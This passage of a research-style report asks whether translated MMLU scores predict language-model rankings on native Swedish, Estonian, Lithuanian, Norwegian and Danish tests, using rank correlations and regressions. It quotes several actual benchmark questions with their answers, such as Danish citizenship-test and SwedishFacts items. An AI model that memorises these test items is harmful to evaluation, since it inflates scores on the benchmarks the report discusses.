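| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | 69.3% |
| Broadcaster's quizzes (NRK-Quiz) | Norwegian | 3,600 | 85.8% |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 668 | 95.4% |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | 97.8% |

The percentages come from GPT-5.2's labels and are probably a little high. In a sample of 500 questions that native speakers also labeled, GPT-5.2 mislabeled 35 of the 181 agnostic questions as sensitive, but only 12 of the 319 sensitive ones as agnostic. The figure for the Estonian school exams is the least certain, because GPT-5.2 also labeled 1,120 of those questions as needing no special knowledge, which would lower the figure from 45% to 31%.

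The Swedish exams barely test the humanities. Of the 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, 125 from a mathematics and physics test, and 80 from the general university entrance exam. The Estonian exams are more mixed and include history, civics and three sciences, but 30% of the questions test Estonian as a second language.

The Norwegian questions come from more than 500 quizzes by NRK, the public broadcaster. *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the northern dialect word *læsta*. The options are "friends", "reading material", "peace and quiet" and "woolen socks".

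Nielsen's *danish-citizen-tests* collects official Danish test papers from 2016 to 2023. One question is whether a judge may wear religious symbols in a Danish courtroom (no). According to Studieskolen's *Indfødsretsprøven*, a guide for people taking the citizenship test, 35 of the test's 45 questions are based on set study material, five concern recent news and five Danish values.

SwedishFacts is the only test without answer options. Two student assistants wrote the questions for Kunz (2025), *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*. Of these, 1,190 are about hosts of a summer radio program on which well-known Swedes talk about their lives, and 102 are about sports events. An easy question is which singing competition Tusse Chiza represented Sweden in (Eurovision). A hard one is what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides at Vätternrundan, a long-distance cycling event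 (Husqvarna).

Questions labeled culturally sensitive in these tests can be about non-local topics. One annotator applied the label to a Lithuanian question about Napoleonic rule in France.

### How closely the rankings agree

The researchers first checked whether the native and translated tests put the models in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

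Suppose translated MMLU ranks three models A, B, C, and a native test ranks them A, C, B. Both tests place A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C. Tau is then (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. (The study uses a version that also adjusts for ties.)

| Native test | Tau | Shared models in the top five | Shared models in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
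| Swedish exams | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Estonian exams | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Norwegian quizzes | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish tests | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that about 384 pairs are in the same order on both tests and 22 are in the opposite order. For SwedishFacts, about 99 pairs are in the opposite order.

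Even where the values were high, the translated MMLU score separated strong models from weak ones but was a poor guide to which strong model was best. The same five models lead on the Swedish exams and on translated MMLU, but only one is in the top three on both, which is the smallest possible overlap between two groups of three drawn from five.

The wide range of model sizes, from about 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, probably raised the agreement, as in the study's comparison of MMLU's sensitive and agnostic questions.

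### What the translated score adds

The researchers therefore asked a harder question: does the translated score help to predict the native score once a model's size and its command of the language are known? They measured command of the language with Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that supplies a short passage with each question, so that a model needs little outside knowledge. For each native test they fitted two regressions, equations that predict one number from others:

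native score = *a* + *b*₁ log(size) + *b*₂ Belebele + error

native score = *a* + *b*₁ log(size) + *b*₂ Belebele + *b*₃ translated MMLU + error

Each equation has its own constants, chosen to make its errors as small as possible. *R*² is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation accounts for, from 0 to 1. Subtracting the first *R*² from the second gives the share that translated MMLU adds, which for the Swedish exams is 0.984 − 0.856 = 0.128.

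The last column of the table divides this gain by the variation that size and Belebele had left unexplained.

| Native test | *R*² without MMLU | *R*² with MMLU | Gain | Gain as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish exams | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 | 89% |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 | 69% |
| Norwegian quizzes | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 | 62% |
| Estonian exams | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 53% |
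| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 | 32% |
| Danish tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 | 18% |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 | 5% |

The gain is larger for SwedishFacts (0.035) than for the Estonian exams (0.024), but only because there was much more left to explain. The SwedishFacts gain is also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.242). If translated MMLU added nothing, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 24% of the time.

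Model size and reading ability already account for 95% of the variation in the Danish scores, so the Danish ranking is quite predictable without translated MMLU. *Gold vs. Translation* classes the evidence for the Danish tests as marginal and treats them as a case where local content weakens the prediction, which is easy to misread as meaning that the Danish ranking is hard to predict.

Size and Belebele are imperfect measures of how good a model is. For example, Llama 4 Scout counts as a model with 109 billion parameters although it uses only 17 billion at a time. If the two measures miss part of a model's general ability, translated MMLU may appear to add something only because it captures that part. To check, the researchers added each model's English MMLU score to both equations. The translated score still made a significant difference for six of the seven tests, so it carries some information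 that the English score lacks. For SwedishFacts, the gain rose to 0.073, with a *p*-value of 0.092. This is weak evidence of a connection between translated MMLU and SwedishFacts, which the main result does not rule out.

### Local questions can be predictable

Translated MMLU is a good guide to performance on the Norwegian quizzes, even though about 86% of their questions are culturally sensitive. Their tau is 0.85, and the translated score accounts for well over half of the variation that remains after controlling for model size and reading ability. The Lithuanian questions are similar. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has few culturally sensitive questions, but its tau is only 0.72.

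The Estonian exception may be due to the test's small size. With 224 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of more than three points, enough to change the order of many models with similar scores. With the 3,600 Norwegian questions, the standard error is less than one point.

Without that small test, tau falls steadily as the share of culturally sensitive questions rises, but only from 0.89 at 14% to 0.82 at 95%. Tau drops to 0.51 on SwedishFacts, which has just 2.4 percentage points more sensitive questions than the Danish tests, so the share of sensitive questions can hardly explain the drop.

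The researchers also compared the rankings on sensitive questions alone and on agnostic questions alone. Agreement was slightly higher on the sensitive questions in six of the seven tests. For the Norwegian quizzes, tau was 0.88 on sensitive questions and 0.82 on agnostic ones, even though MMLU's sensitive questions are mostly about the United States. Models that answer more questions about the United States correctly apparently tend to do the same for Norway, perhaps because larger models store more facts of every kind.

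How obscure the facts are may matter more. The Danish citizenship test draws mainly on set study material about laws, institutions and well-known history, topics that many websites probably cover. Few pages are likely to mention the brand of Stig Johansson's bicycle, yet both kinds of fact count as culturally sensitive.

Kunz's results fit this explanation. EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, scored 23.1% on SwedishFacts in Swedish, close to the 25.0% of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is three times as large. A version of Llama 3 8B with further training on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text correctly answered 134 questions that the original model had missed, but missed 92 that the original had answered correctly. The new correct answers were mainly about people little known abroad, such as Swedish television presenters. As with the Basque models, this kind of knowledge depended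 on the text a model was trained on, which neither its size nor a reading test measures.

### Open answers as a rival explanation

SwedishFacts differs from the other six tests in format as well as content, because a model has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list.

An Igbo benchmark illustrates how much question format can affect scores. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 59 questions with and without answer options, in English and Igbo. GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct open answer only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0%. The open version was also more demanding, because models had to explain the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences, and only one person graded the answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not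 Decoded* (2026), which compared 18 open models on myths from ten cultures, also found higher accuracy when models selected an answer (67% on average) than when they generated one (26%).

A drop in scores doesn't by itself change a ranking, but it can bring many models so close together that their order is mostly chance. On the Igbo questions, seven of the eight models gave at most eight fully correct open answers out of about 177. SwedishFacts is probably less affected, because the nine models Kunz tested in Swedish scored between 1.9% and 25.0%, and with nearly 1,300 questions the standard errors are about one point or less.

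Marking is a more likely source of trouble. Kunz's main measure checks whether the words of the expected answer appear in the model's response. Llama 3 8B got credit for saying that Sven-Göran Eriksson was a soccer coach, although it went on to list teams he had never managed. A model that gives longer answers has more chances to include the right words. The language of the response also affects the score. The Llama model with extra Scandinavian training scored 23.1% on the Swedish questions but only 13.0% on the English versions, because it kept answering in Swedish. The length and language of responses don't affect multiple-choice scores in this way, so they could lower tau even if the models' knowledge of Sweden matched their MMLU scores.

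SwedishFacts lies close to the downward trend in added variance among the six multiple-choice tests, which would suggest that content alone could explain its result. This evidence is weak because the trend through six points is not statistically significant, and the added variance depends heavily on how much model size and Belebele have already explained. A direct comparison would test the same 29 models on a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts, or on the Danish questions without their answer options.

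### Few models, and rankings instead of levels

A sample of 29 models is small for equations with up to four constants, and the models are not independent, since they belong to 17 families whose members often share training data and methods. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 29 models, the estimated gain for the Swedish exams ranged from 0.038 to 0.253 in 95% of the samples. When they left out one family at a time, translated MMLU remained a significant predictor in every case for the Swedish exams, the Estonian exams, the Norwegian quizzes and the Lithuanian questions. The Danish result lost significance when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family was left out, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it without Qwen.

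All 29 models have published weights, and none is a leading commercial model such as Claude Mythos 5. Translated MMLU ranked models least reliably near the top, where scores differ by only a few points. A model trained specifically on local text may also do better on local questions than its translated MMLU score would predict. For example, one Basque model beat GPT-4o on local trivia but lost to it on world trivia.

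Translated MMLU scores can also predict how models rank on local knowledge without showing how well they score on it. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on translated MMLU and 60%, 50% and 40% on a test of local history, tau is 1 and a regression on the translated scores fits perfectly, although every model does 30 points worse on local history. Someone with the regression equation could correct for that difference, but a developer's report gives only the translated score.

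Benchmarks written originally in a language do not always test local knowledge. INCLUDE uses native exam questions in every language it covers, but about 69% of the Lithuanian questions are culturally sensitive, compared with 17% of the Estonian ones. A high INCLUDE score in Estonian would therefore be weak evidence that a model knows about Estonia. Danish institutions could run the Danish citizenship and residence tests themselves, since the tests are public and have only 668 distinct questions.
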